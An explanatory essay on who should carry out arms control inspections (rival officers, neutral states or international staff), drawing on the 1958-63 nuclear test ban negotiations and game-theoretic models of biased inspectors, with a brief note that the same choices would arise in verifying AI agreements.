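# Inspection by rivals in arms control: impartiality, access and effectiveness, and what follows for AI

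## Who can inspect, and what inspection is for

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and the states that sign them usually want to check that the others comply. They often do this by sending inspectors to count missiles, watch factory gates or visit chemical plants. Under some agreements, each party sends its own officers into the other's bases. This is reciprocal inspection, which diplomats in the early 1960s called "sides inspection". Under other agreements, the inspectors come from neutral states or the staff of an international organisation. The choice affects how hard the inspectors look, what the inspected party (the host) is willing to show them, and who believes their report. Rival states or companies that agreed to limits on AI would face the same choice, and their inspectors would examine chips and test results.

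### What verification is for

Inspection is one part of verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. Besides inspections, the information comes from the parties' declarations about themselves, and from satellites and intercepted signals, which treaties call "national technical means". Inspectors often work from the declarations. For example, if a state lists forty launchers at a base, the inspectors go there and count them.

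The first of verification's three purposes is to detect violations. No system catches everything, so the usual test is whether it has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to respond. The smaller the arsenals, the smaller the violation that counts as significant. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 per cent of 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could be decisive once everyone else has none.

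Inspection can deter cheating even when detection is not certain. A government considering cheating cannot know whether or when inspectors will find out, and several overlapping sources of information make the risk harder to judge. But as UNIDIR notes, this works only on a government that minds being caught. If a government is ready to bear the consequences, inspection can do little more than give warning.

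The remaining purpose is reassurance. A state that is keeping the agreement wants to prove it, and its neighbours want the proof. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), asks to whom a state is demonstrating its compliance. When the Soviet Union showed that it was keeping to an arms treaty, for example, the audience could have been the US President or the US Senate, and the two might have wanted different evidence. Reassurance can also be abused, since a violator who hides things well can cite an inspection report that found no violation as proof of compliance.

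These aims are not contentious. In *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that verification can promote compliance and "deter, detect and help to address non-compliance". But governments disagree about how much verification they can tolerate. The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arms has expired with no successor, and some governments now cite a lack of trust as their reason for not negotiating another. Mayhew and colleagues answer that parties verify because they do not trust each other, and that trust may come afterwards.

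### The main kinds of inspection

- A baseline inspection checks the figures that a party declares when the agreement starts.
- A routine inspection follows a schedule that the host knows in advance, and it implies no suspicion.
- A short-notice inspection leaves the host little time to move or hide anything.
- Continuous monitoring at a gate, or "portal monitoring", keeps inspectors or instruments at a factory exit day and night to check what leaves.
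- A challenge inspection takes place because one party suspects a violation and demands a look.

Challenge inspections are especially awkward because demanding one is itself an accusation. A government may demand one to embarrass a rival or to see something unrelated to the treaty. Some treaties therefore make the accuser pay for an unjustified demand. Many also let the other members vote, either to stop an inspection that would otherwise go ahead (a "red light" rule) or to approve one before it can start (a "green light" rule). The party that demands an inspection need not carry it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a government can demand one, and the staff of an international organisation then conduct it.

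### Five possible inspectors

There are five possible kinds of inspector. The host can inspect itself, or the opposing party can send its own personnel. The opposing sides can choose or supply the members of a mixed body. Neutral states can lend inspectors. Or the parties can set up an international inspectorate, a standing body whose inspectors answer to it and not to their governments. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though some treaties depart from it.

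| Inspector | Who pays | Who instructs | Who receives the findings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host itself | The host | The host's government | The host's government, which then makes a declaration to the others |
| The opposing party | The inspectors' government, though the host often provides transport and lodging | The inspectors' government, within the treaty's rules | The inspectors' government, with a report to the host |
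| A mixed body | Both sides, in agreed shares | A board or commission on which both sides sit | Both sides together |
| Neutral states | The parties, the neutral states, or both | The parties, through an agreed mandate; the neutral governments may keep a say | Both parties |
| An international inspectorate | All member states, usually on a scale that roughly follows national income | The head of the organisation's staff | The head of the organisation's staff, who passes them to member states |

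The last column matters because a government that hears first from its own inspectors can publish what they found, raise it quietly, or say nothing for now to protect an intelligence source. Two parties that receive the same report on the same day have less of that choice. Egypt and Israel are in this position under their 1979 peace treaty. The force that has watched the Sinai draws on eleven countries and reports directly to both governments, according to *On-Site Inspections*, a paper from the Arms Control Association, an American group.

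Inspectors do not always fit one row. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are professional staff who answer to the organisation and not to their own governments. Other bodies rely on seconded inspectors, whom a government lends and continues to pay. An inspector seconded by the host's rival therefore works for an international body but is paid by the rival.

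### What "impartial" can mean

People who call an inspector impartial may mean any of three things. One is independence from the host, which neither pays the inspector nor controls the inspector's career. Another is independence from the host's rival. The third is even-handed judgement, so that the same evidence would produce the same finding whichever side it hurt.

Even-handed judgement is impartiality in the strict sense, meaning that the findings do not depend on which side gains from them. The two sorts of independence describe an inspector's position. Outsiders can look up who pays an inspector but cannot directly observe whether the inspector judges fairly, so they tend to use independence as a proxy for fairness.

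Independence is an imperfect stand-in for impartiality. A rival's inspector is independent of the host but not of the rival. The inspector may still report honestly that a base is in order, out of professional pride or because the host's officers will inspect the rival's bases next month. An inspector from a neutral state may have no ties to either side and still judge badly, perhaps by softening every finding to avoid a quarrel. In a mixed body, each member leans toward one side. These biases are meant to cancel out, but they may produce deadlock instead.

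International staff face this problem too. Chayes (2006), a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, observes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that the move from parties checking each other to outside organisations created a new source of distrust, because it raised doubts about those organisations' objectivity and competence. Part of the difficulty is that few states own good spy satellites. UNIDIR warns that an inspectorate that comes to rely on one or a few countries for intelligence may compromise its impartiality. Its staff can be formally independent of the host's rival and still spend their time following up that rival's leads.

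### Detecting and convincing

The effectiveness of an inspection depends on how likely it is to detect a violation and how likely it is to convince those who must act on it. The United Nations' 1988 verification principles include both in the phrase "clear and convincing evidence".

SIPRI describes several stages from measurement to response. Somebody gathers data, processes and analyses them, and decides whether the event looks like a violation. Politicians then decide how much it matters and what to do. People find it fairly easy to agree on what the evidence shows, but much harder to agree on what it means. SIPRI gives the example of a treaty that forbids a missile's owner to raise its lifting power by more than 5 per cent. If the instruments can establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence, both sides may accept the reading and still disagree about whether the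 owner has cheated.

Inspectors also have to balance false alarms against missed violations. If they report every oddity, they will miss little, but people will stop listening after enough mistaken accusations. Waiting for certainty protects their reputation but means they miss some violations.

An inspector may be right and still fail to convince the governments that decide how to act. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State showed the UN Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at an Iraqi chemical weapons site. The Arms Control Association reports that they were probably water trucks and that UN inspectors had already seen them up close. Chayes judges that the UN team's findings were more accurate than US intelligence, but the US-led invasion went ahead in March.

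The choice of inspector can raise one part of effectiveness and lower the other. In an invented case, two rivals, Norland and Sudland, have signed a treaty with thirty other states to limit mobile missile launchers. One long building at a Norland missile base is locked, and the commander says it holds radio equipment that the treaty doesn't cover.

Suppose first that the inspectors are Sudland's own officers. They have seen their government's satellite photographs of heavy vehicles near the building at night, they know what a launcher's tyre tracks look like, and missing a launcher would end their careers. If one is hidden there, say that 8 times in 10 they conclude that it is. Sudland believes them at once. The thirty other states hear an accusation from Norland's enemy, and Norland replies that the officers were after its radios, so say that those states accept the finding only 3 times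 in 10.

If the team comes from two neutral states instead, Norland worries less about the inspectors and gives them more access. But Sudland withholds its best photographs because they would reveal how good its satellites are, and the inspectors have seldom seen a launcher, so they recognise a hidden one 4 times in 10. When they report one, the thirty states believe them 8 times in 10.

If the thirty states must act together, for instance by imposing sanctions, the rival's team leads to action with probability 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent, and the neutral team with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. The neutral team does better even though it detects violations half as often. If the only response that counts is Sudland's own, such as leaving the treaty, the rival's team does better. Sudland would respond to a violation 80 per cent of the time if its own officers inspected, but only 40 per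 cent of the time if the neutral team did, even if it believed every neutral accusation. These figures are made up, and different ones could give different results, but they show that nobody can rank the two teams without first saying who has to be convinced.

A clean report, by contrast, reassures Sudland more when it comes from its own officers. Suppose Sudland initially sees a 20 per cent chance of a hidden launcher, and neither team ever raises a false alarm. A clean report from its own officers lowers that to about 5 per cent. One from the neutral team, which misses more than it finds, lowers it only to about 13 per cent. The thirty other states may also give weight to a clean report from Sudland's officers, because those officers would have been glad to find something.

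The thirty states have their own interest in inspection. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that when nuclear powers verify only each other, other states have to take their compliance on trust.

### Access, and how a host can manage it

Access covers which places, objects, records and people an inspector may examine, and how soon after asking. Advocates of strict inspection call for access "anytime, anywhere", which treaties almost never grant. Each party wants to see everything on the other side and show little on its own, but the rules normally apply equally to both, so each gets roughly as much access as it is willing to give.

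Hosts with nothing illegal to hide still have reasons to limit what inspectors see. A current list of missile locations would help an enemy target the missiles as well as help an inspector count them. According to SIPRI, it is virtually impossible to build a monitoring device that collects only evidence relevant to the treaty, and a trained officer walking through a base can hardly avoid noticing other things too. Companies also worry about revealing manufacturing secrets. Some treaties therefore let the host reject particular inspectors, or inspectors of a particular nationality.

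The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that let the host shield secrets during an inspection while still answering the inspector's question. The host may cover equipment that the treaty does not cover with shrouds, switch off computers, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of visiting them all. Under the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could x-ray a missile's canister, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal the design. In each case, somebody had to settle exactly what the inspector needed to know before the two sides could look for the least revealing way to find out.

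The inspectors in Norland need to determine whether the building contains a launcher. If a launcher is 18 metres long and the longest clear space inside is 12 metres, they can settle this with a tape measure, and the radios can stay covered. If the space is 30 metres long, they will want to walk its length and feel or measure anything large under a cover. Because a shroud can hide a launcher as easily as a radio, UNIDIR distinguishes managed access, which a treaty permits, from concealment, which means illegally hiding relevant evidence.

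Instruments can replace some direct observation, but the host then fears that the device records more than it should, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it. Mayhew and colleagues call the remedy for the first problem an "information barrier", which keeps the secret data from the inspectors, and the remedy for the second "authentication", which assures the inspectors that the reading is genuine.

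## The case for reciprocal inspection, as argued in the test ban talks

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on nuclear weapon tests, and they spent much of that time arguing about who would check compliance. Underground tests caused most of the disagreement, because seismic instruments can detect a buried explosion but cannot always tell a small one from an earthquake. A ban therefore needed people to run the instruments and others to visit the sites of unexplained tremors.

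Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out what such a system would require. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, roughly a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, their report was unclear about who would staff the posts and how the controlling organisation would decide whether to visit a site.

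### Who would run the control posts

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) follows the dispute over staffing the control posts through the negotiating records. The Western governments first proposed an international staff at every post, with no technical jobs for citizens of the host country. With 61 people at each post, the network would have needed about 10,000 staff, when the whole UN Secretariat had little more than 4,000. The Soviet Union wanted the host's own citizens to run each post while one or two "control officers" from the other side watched them. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, described this as each side controlling the other. The officers would seal the instruments, be present when the staff removed and processed data, and countersign each report or record their dissent.

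Both sides worried about loyalty. The West argued that Soviet technicians who saw signs of a secret Soviet test would be torn between their country and the organisation, and would probably choose their country. Tsarapkin replied that Westerners already dominated the staffs of the major international organisations, so Soviet citizens had no guarantee of getting the important jobs.

The Soviet government also said that the West might use the organisation for spying. Western negotiators played this down, but the fear had some basis. Jacobson and Stein report that the CIA counted "opening up" the Soviet Union among the benefits of a test ban. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes an earlier example, President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft survey their territory. He made it partly out of fear of a surprise attack, but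 the flights would also have given American planners the good target data they lacked for a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, defended the international staff by arguing that nobody could make the instruments tamperproof, so their readings were only as reliable as the people who tended them. At the same time, a panel of American scientists was recommending unmanned stations on the assumption that engineers could make them tamperproof, and Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction. Many State Department officials also wanted an international staff because they hoped that a working control system would give the world practice in international government.

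The two sides then moved much closer together. In July 1959 the West offered to divide each post's staff into thirds: one Soviet, one American and British, and one from other countries. The Soviet Union accepted this in December but wanted the last third split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted states. It said that otherwise the organisation's chief could fill that third with Western allies, giving the West 20 of the 30 places. The West thought a fixed formula too rigid, because alliances change and some countries fit no category. By the end of 1960 the two sides still had not resolved the small difference that remained.

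### The "troika" and the Western drafts

The Soviet Union had already agreed that one Administrator would run the system, but in March 1961 Tsarapkin demanded a council of three instead. The council, known as the "troika", would have one member each for the Soviet side, the Western side and the neutral states, and the three would have to act "in agreement". Tsarapkin justified the demand by attacking the UN Secretary-General's conduct in the Congo, where the Soviet government believed that a supposedly neutral official had worked against it. The West refused because any one member could have stopped an inspection by withholding agreement.

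The Western draft treaty of April 1961 kept the single Administrator but conceded equal numbers for the two sides on the governing commission and a veto over the total budget for each of the three nuclear powers. It also kept the division of staff into thirds, but went further for on-site inspections. The technical staff of a team on Soviet soil would be entirely American or British, and that of a team on American or British soil would be entirely Soviet. The international organisation's most intrusive work would therefore have been reciprocal inspection.

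On 30 August 1961 the United States offered to fill half of each team with people from uncommitted states. That evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. In November it proposed a treaty with no international control, under which each country would rely on the detection instruments it already had.

A new Western draft in August 1962 moved back towards an international inspectorate. Host countries would run the control posts on their own soil, with an international observer at each newly built one, and the chief official could choose inspection teams freely as long as they included nobody from the inspected country. But when the instruments recorded more unexplained events than the treaty allowed inspectors to visit, the Americans or British would still choose which events on Soviet territory to examine, and the Soviet Union would choose among those on American and British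 territory.

The draft also dealt with the bias of host-run posts. Data from a country's own stations could make an event on its territory eligible for inspection but could not be used to rule out an inspection.

### Three inspections or seven

In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. His conditions would now count as managed access. Soviet crews would fly the inspectors to the site in Soviet aircraft with screened windows, and the inspectors could not carry cameras. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten.

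By March 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union would have 50 to 75 unidentified seismic events a year, so three inspections would cover 4 to 6 per cent of them and seven would cover 9 to 14 per cent. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the difference could not matter much to either country, and that the negotiators should settle on a number and move on to the make-up of the inspection team. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the disagreement was about more than the number. The Soviet Union refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West accepted its number, while the West would not agree to a number until it knew what inspectors could do.

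The governments never settled who would be on the teams. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal and provided for no inspectors.

### Finkelstein's argument

Lawrence Finkelstein, a vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the case for reciprocal inspection in *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962), published a month before Khrushchev's letter. He argues that if inspection exists mainly to reassure the principal parties, and those parties are two hostile blocs, then having them inspect each other may work as well as an impartial system, and perhaps better. He gives four reasons.

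He first argues that a government can trust inspection more when it sends its own people, because it worries less about sabotage, incompetence or unreliable staff and can judge how much weight their report deserves. Jacobson and Stein's account of the talks supports this. They record that the US Atomic Energy Commission at one point refused to regard any instrument run by Soviet technicians as reliable. However, only the inspecting government gains this advantage, and the host may trust its rival's officers less than anyone else.

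Reciprocal inspection also gets findings directly and promptly to the government that must decide how to respond. The April 1961 draft was weak on this point because it did not clearly give governments a right to see the data. Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined that draft in *Alternative Approaches to the International Organization of Disarmament* (1962). Jacobson and Stein cite their study for the worry that the organisation might withhold vital information. The remedy did not require rival inspectors, since the August 1962 draft gave every party the right to inspect the data and the staff's reports on them. This advantage therefore depends more on how a treaty distributes findings than on who collects them.

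Finkelstein's third reason for reciprocal inspection is that the parties need not agree on staff, budgets or voting, which he says had "plagued" every post-war negotiation on disarmament. He calls the gain marginal, and that seems right. Reciprocal inspection would have removed the quarrels over thirds, vetoes and the troika, which took up years, but the two sides would still have had to agree on how many inspections to allow and what inspectors could do. The talks stalled on those questions in 1963. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by mid-1960 the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty.

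Finkelstein's last reason is that reciprocal inspection is candid, because both sides acknowledge that "an adversary relationship exists" and each is responsible for reassuring the other. They may also be able to settle doubts privately, without a public forum that tempts them to make propaganda. He concedes that they would lose the pressure to compromise that such a forum can bring. The letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy illustrate both points. Private contact produced the first Soviet offer of inspections in more than a year, but it also left the two governments disputing what an American had said in a closed meeting.

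Finkelstein distinguishes reciprocal inspection, which lets rivals into each other's territory, from the Soviet proposal of November 1961. He objected that the proposal added nothing to the instruments each country already had, not that it lacked an international staff. He quotes with approval a *New Republic* editorial which said that the United States had burdened its negotiators with the "facade" of international control, although no system it had proposed could catch every Soviet test. Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, similarly told senators he thought that under the August 1962 system a country could explode two or three kilotons in loose soil with some confidence that seismic instruments would miss it. If the instruments missed a test, no inspector of any nationality would be sent.

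### When reciprocal inspection should work

Finkelstein says the parties to reciprocal inspection should be few and should fall into sides, as the two Cold War blocs did, though he allows for exceptions such as the Antarctic Treaty. With many parties and no clear sides, it is harder to say who should inspect whom, and nobody may bother to inspect a country without an active rival.

He also says inspection must not intrude too deeply. If inspectors had to question employees of the Atomic Energy Commission in detail, he expected Americans to prefer an international team to "teams of Communists". William Colby, a former head of the CIA, later made the same point about the secret workshops of Lockheed, an aircraft manufacturer. According to SIPRI, he doubted that the company would like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

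That is a fair prediction about American opinion, but it does not show that an international team would protect secrets better. Finkelstein himself thought that any acceptable international staff would include many citizens of Communist countries, whose governments rejected the idea of impartial service. Lockheed might still find a Soviet engineer on the team, along with engineers from several other countries that wanted to build better aircraft. An organisation can keep such people away from sensitive sites, just as the Western drafts barred inspectors from teams working in their own countries, but every exclusion makes the staff less international and gives someone a reason to object.

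The condition is also based only on the host's feelings. The harder an inspection is to interpret, the more the other side may want its own experts there. In April 1961 the West reserved the on-site teams for its own nationals but accepted mixed staff at the control posts, the opposite of what Finkelstein's rule implies. The Soviet Union did not insist on neutrals for the intrusive work. At one stage it proposed teams drawn half from each side, so that its own people would be present when the foreigners inspected.

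Khrushchev's conditions suggest another way to handle deep intrusion, which is to limit what any inspector can see. Screened windows and a ban on cameras restrict an American and a Swede equally, so the inspector's nationality matters less when the host can hide whatever is irrelevant to the inspection. Such measures do not help when the secret lies in the very thing the inspector must examine. The host then has to decide who it would least mind knowing the secret, and an international team is the better choice only if the host believes its members will not pass what they learn to the rival.

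### Persuading everyone else

Western officials also wanted an international inspectorate because, according to Jacobson and Stein, they dreaded knowing that the Soviet Union had cheated and being unable to prove it. Their main response to cheating would be to resume their own tests, and they assumed that voters at home and governments in uncommitted countries would condemn this unless the evidence was beyond dispute. An accusation by American inspectors might not be enough. Jacobson and Stein note that this assumption about how others would react was unproven and made little allowance for governments' ability to shape opinion.

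Finkelstein answers that a reciprocal system does not shut others out. The rivals could invite other countries to join in collecting information, or share what they found with selected governments or with all of them. A government could seek outside support if it needed it before responding to a violation, or deal with the matter quietly if it preferred.

This reply works best if the rivals make the arrangement in advance. If American inspectors find a suspicious crater and then invite a neutral geologist to look at it, the host can refuse to admit the geologist unless the treaty already gives outsiders a right to come. Sharing data afterwards avoids that problem, but the accuser has an interest in the outcome and chooses what outsiders see. Formal models of biased reporting examine this problem in detail. A standing rule that all data go to all members, like the one in the August 1962 draft,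 would meet this objection better than an invitation made during a dispute.

Under international inspection, too, a country has to persuade others that cheating has occurred. Under the August 1962 draft, a country that detected cheating and wanted to leave the treaty lawfully would have had to request a conference of all the parties, then wait until it ended or sixty days had passed. Jacobson and Stein point out that many of the parties might care more about saving the treaty than about Western security, and that arguing an ambiguous case before them could be embarrassing. The accuser would have had more credibility than under a reciprocal system, but the evidence would have been just as doubtful.

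### A staff in two parts

Finkelstein expected some agreements to need an international organisation anyway, because they had too many parties or required inspections that were too intrusive. For these he proposed a staff with two divisions. Impartial managers, probably from countries outside the main dispute, would run the organisation under a single Administrator. The inspectors would come mostly from the rival powers and openly represent them, but the managers would direct their work.

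In a test ban, for example, the managers could send a team to investigate an unexplained tremor in Siberia and make sure that the team reached the right place. The searchers could be American and British specialists, who would have a strong incentive to search well. Their governments would receive the data and decide what the data meant. Finkelstein thought the organisation could leave that judgement to governments, since no great power would let a vote decide its response to a threat.

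The April 1961 draft already had something like this arrangement, but it also barred all staff from taking instructions from any government. Finkelstein thought this would confuse them, because an American chosen for a team because he was American could hardly be sure what impartiality required of him. He argued that it was better to admit that some staff represented their countries and to stop national disagreements from obstructing their work.

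He would have preferred a wholly impartial staff, provided that its data flowed freely to governments, but he judged it "unattainable". The staff would have to include many people from Communist countries, which did not accept that an official could be impartial, so at best it would be partly impartial and partly national. This argument depends on the politics of 1962. It is also weaker than it seems, because a government can reject impartiality in principle while some of its citizens do honest work, and a staff can be useful without being perfectly neutral. Still, an inspectorate cannot reassure a major party that regards it as a tool of the other side.

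Jacobson and Stein cite Iklé's RAND study for a different criticism, that the West, by mixing impartial and reciprocal elements in 1961, had given a determined violator ample opportunity to block the system. Finkelstein's two-part staff also mixes the two. He tries to protect it by denying the rivals a veto over the conduct of inspections, but he warns that a veto over the budget or the choice of Administrator could cripple the system just as surely. The great powers had demanded those vetoes, and the West had conceded both. To get Finkelstein's managers, the two sides would therefore have had to reopen the arguments about staff, budgets and votes that reciprocal inspection was supposed to avoid.

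In *Arms Control Agreements*, which began as work for the US disarmament agency, Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968) still asked how to divide inspection between adversaries and international bodies, and how to recruit staff who were both competent and impartial. One plan they examined, a 1964 Polish proposal to freeze nuclear weapons in Central Europe, would have assigned inspection to a mixed body with equal numbers from NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

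## What formal models predict about biased inspectors

The arguments of the early 1960s depended on guesses about how governments and inspectors would behave. In the same years, mathematicians began to model such guesses as games, in which each player chooses the best reply to what the other is likely to do. Economists and political scientists later modeled when people should believe a biased source and when a state can safely let inspectors in.

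### The inspection game

In the original game, which Melvin Dresher devised for arms control, an inspector can make fewer visits than there are periods to watch, and the host wants to commit one violation undetected. Both have to be unpredictable, because each could exploit a pattern in the other's timing. If the inspector always came in January, for example, the host would cheat in February.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for each side's best plan. In the smallest case, there are two months and one visit, and the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 by missing it. The inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of one third and otherwise wait. Waiting is more likely in this plan because the host can count visits and, once the only one has been used, can cheat in the second month without risk.

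Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that inspectors do better if they can commit in advance to a random schedule. The host then stays within the rules for as long as the inspectors have visits left. A treaty that grants a fixed number of visits and has the inspectors draw sites by lot creates this kind of commitment, whoever the inspectors are. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys how the theory spread from disarmament to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

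In Dresher's game, the inspector catches every violation that happens during a visit, so the game cannot show who should inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes later "imperfect" games in which inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. In these games, it matters which of the two errors an inspector tends to make.

In the earlier example of Norland and Sudland, with invented numbers, Norland gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 20 from a detected one. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings Norland 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p on average, which is 10 − 30p. Cheating therefore leaves Norland worse off on average once p exceeds one third. The chance of detection is the share of sites that inspectors visit multiplied by the share of violations they detect at those sites.

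Norland has 100 bases, and inspectors visit a random selection each year. Sudland's officers detect 80 per cent of violations at the bases they visit, so they need to visit 42 to deter Norland from cheating. A neutral team that detects 60 per cent needs to visit 56. But Norland may trust Sudland's officers so little that it keeps them out of many buildings. If this cuts their detection rate to 50 per cent, they need to visit 67 bases, and the neutral team, though less keen, can deter Norland with fewer visits.

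This calculation assumes that punishment always follows detection. If other states act on only half of Sudland's correct accusations, and Norland keeps its gain the rest of the time, an 80 per cent detection rate deters no better than a 40 per cent one. Sudland's officers would then have to visit 84 bases.

### What a report is worth

Whether other states act depends on what they believe, and they know that a rival may accuse an innocent host. As before, suppose the chance of a violation is 20 per cent, but now both teams can make false accusations. The neutral team reports a violation 60 per cent of the time when there is one, and makes a false accusation 5 per cent of the time when there is none. For Sudland's officers, the figures are 80 and 30 per cent.

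In 1,000 such inspections, 200 would involve a violation. The neutral team would make 120 correct accusations and 40 false ones, so its accusations would be right 75 per cent of the time. Sudland's officers would make 160 correct accusations and 240 false ones, so theirs would be right only 40 per cent of the time. Sudland's clean reports, however, would be more reliable. The neutral team would issue 840 clean reports, of which 80 (9.5 per cent) would have missed a violation. Sudland's officers would issue 600, of which 40 (6.7 per cent) would have missed one.

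| Inspector | Detects a real violation | Accuses an innocent host | Chance of a violation after a clean report | Chance of a violation after an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral team | 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| Keen rival | 80% | 30% | 6.7% | 40% |
| Hostile rival with no extra skill | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |

As in the earlier example, the keen rival's clean report reassures more than the neutral team's, and its accusation persuades less. The rival in the last row accuses freely but detects no more than the neutral team, so its clean report and its accusation are both weaker evidence. An enemy's clean report is therefore especially reassuring only if enmity makes inspectors search better.

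False accusations also weaken deterrence. If other states punish every accusation, Norland risks losing 20 even when it keeps the treaty, so it has less to gain by keeping it. With the error rates above, Sudland's officers would need to visit 56 bases instead of 42, and the neutral team 59 instead of 56, which cuts the rival's advantage from 14 bases to 3.

Other states would need to know these error rates to interpret the reports correctly, but the rates are not published under any treaty. Experiments with partisan election observers and paid auditors give some idea of such rates outside arms control.

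### Why a neutral may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, found that a biased mediator can be more credible than a neutral one. In his model, one state must decide how much to demand from another without knowing whether the other would fight. A mediator with some private information about this can advise the first state. The mediator can't prove its claims and faces no penalty for lying, which economists call "cheap talk".

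A mediator who cares only about preventing war will always warn that the opponent is ready to fight, because the warning makes the listener demand less. The listener knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who shares some of the listener's aims would encourage a large demand if it looked safe, so the listener can believe that mediator's warning. Kydd's 2002 working version also sets an upper limit on useful bias. A mediator who wants even more for the listener than the listener does will urge large demands whatever the facts, and so loses credibility too.

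Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, sent Viktor Chernomyrdin as an envoy, and he helped to convince the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic that NATO might invade. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, warned Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. Haig admitted that he sympathized with Britain. The cases fit the model but hardly test it, since the weeks of NATO bombing before Chernomyrdin succeeded may also have helped to convince Milosevic.

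A neutral inspector who mainly wants the treaty to survive resembles Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Such an inspector has a reason to report that all is well, so Sudland may discount a clean report. An accusation deserves more weight because the inspector would rather not make one. Sudland's own officers would like to catch Norland breaking the treaty, so their clean reports deserve more weight than their accusations. Kydd's reasoning thus leads to the same pattern as the invented figures, but it starts from the inspectors' motives instead of their error rates.

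The comparison is limited because inspectors can bring back photographs and measurements, while Kydd's mediator can offer only words. Inspectors also return year after year and can build a record. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can outweigh limited bias. But it also finds that when the task is to build trust between two parties, a mediator biased toward one of them is ineffective, and so is one who cares only about cooperation. The useful mediator has a stake in the issue but moderate views on it. Kydd's work therefore supports using a rival's inspectors to advise their own government more than using them as witnesses whom both sides must believe.

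### Opposed advocates

States that hear Sudland's accusation will usually also hear Norland's denial. Economists have studied this situation mostly with courts in mind, where a judge hears two interested parties.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can hide a document but cannot forge one. A well-informed and sceptical decision-maker may then not need competition. If Norland could easily prove that a building is empty and refuses to, the decision-maker concludes that it is not. Competition helps most when the decision-maker knows less and the parties' interests are sharply opposed, because each party will then reveal what the other hides.

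In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to both sides make their cases. Shin finds that listening to both sides is strictly better, even if the arbitrator would on average have been as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. When neither side proves its case, the arbitrator can rule against the side that should have found proof easier to get, because that side's failure to produce it is informative. In the 1996 version, Shin traces the result to increasing returns: each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of improvements in the arbitrator's.

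The models above assume that the parties already have information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to motivate people to gather it when their reward depends on the final decision. An investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence for the other, because the two findings would cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. Using two advocates, one for each side, avoids this problem. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

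This is the best theoretical support for Finkelstein's view that rivals will search well. A neutral inspector who is paid the same whether or not he reports a violation has no personal reason to climb into the roof space. Sudland's officer does have a reason to search there, and Norland has a strong reason to offer any innocent explanation for what he finds.

However, other models of the same choice give mixed results. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a system in which each party submits only its most favourable evidence with one in which a neutral investigator averages everything found. The parties know more but the investigator is unbiased, and neither system is always better.

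These models also assume conditions that arms inspection lacks. There is usually no judge whose ruling binds both sides, and third states may favour an ally whatever the evidence. A litigant can look for evidence without the opponent's permission, whereas Sudland's officers can search Norland's base only as far as Norland allows.

### When evidence can be false

An inspector could exaggerate what a photograph shows, and a host could repaint a launcher or alter a logbook. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who can distort evidence, where larger distortions take more resources. An arbiter must set an amount, such as the damages one party owes. If the true amount is close to what everyone expected, neither party testifies. If it is far off, only the party it favours testifies, and that party exaggerates. The arbiter expects the exaggeration, corrects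 for it and reaches the right figure.

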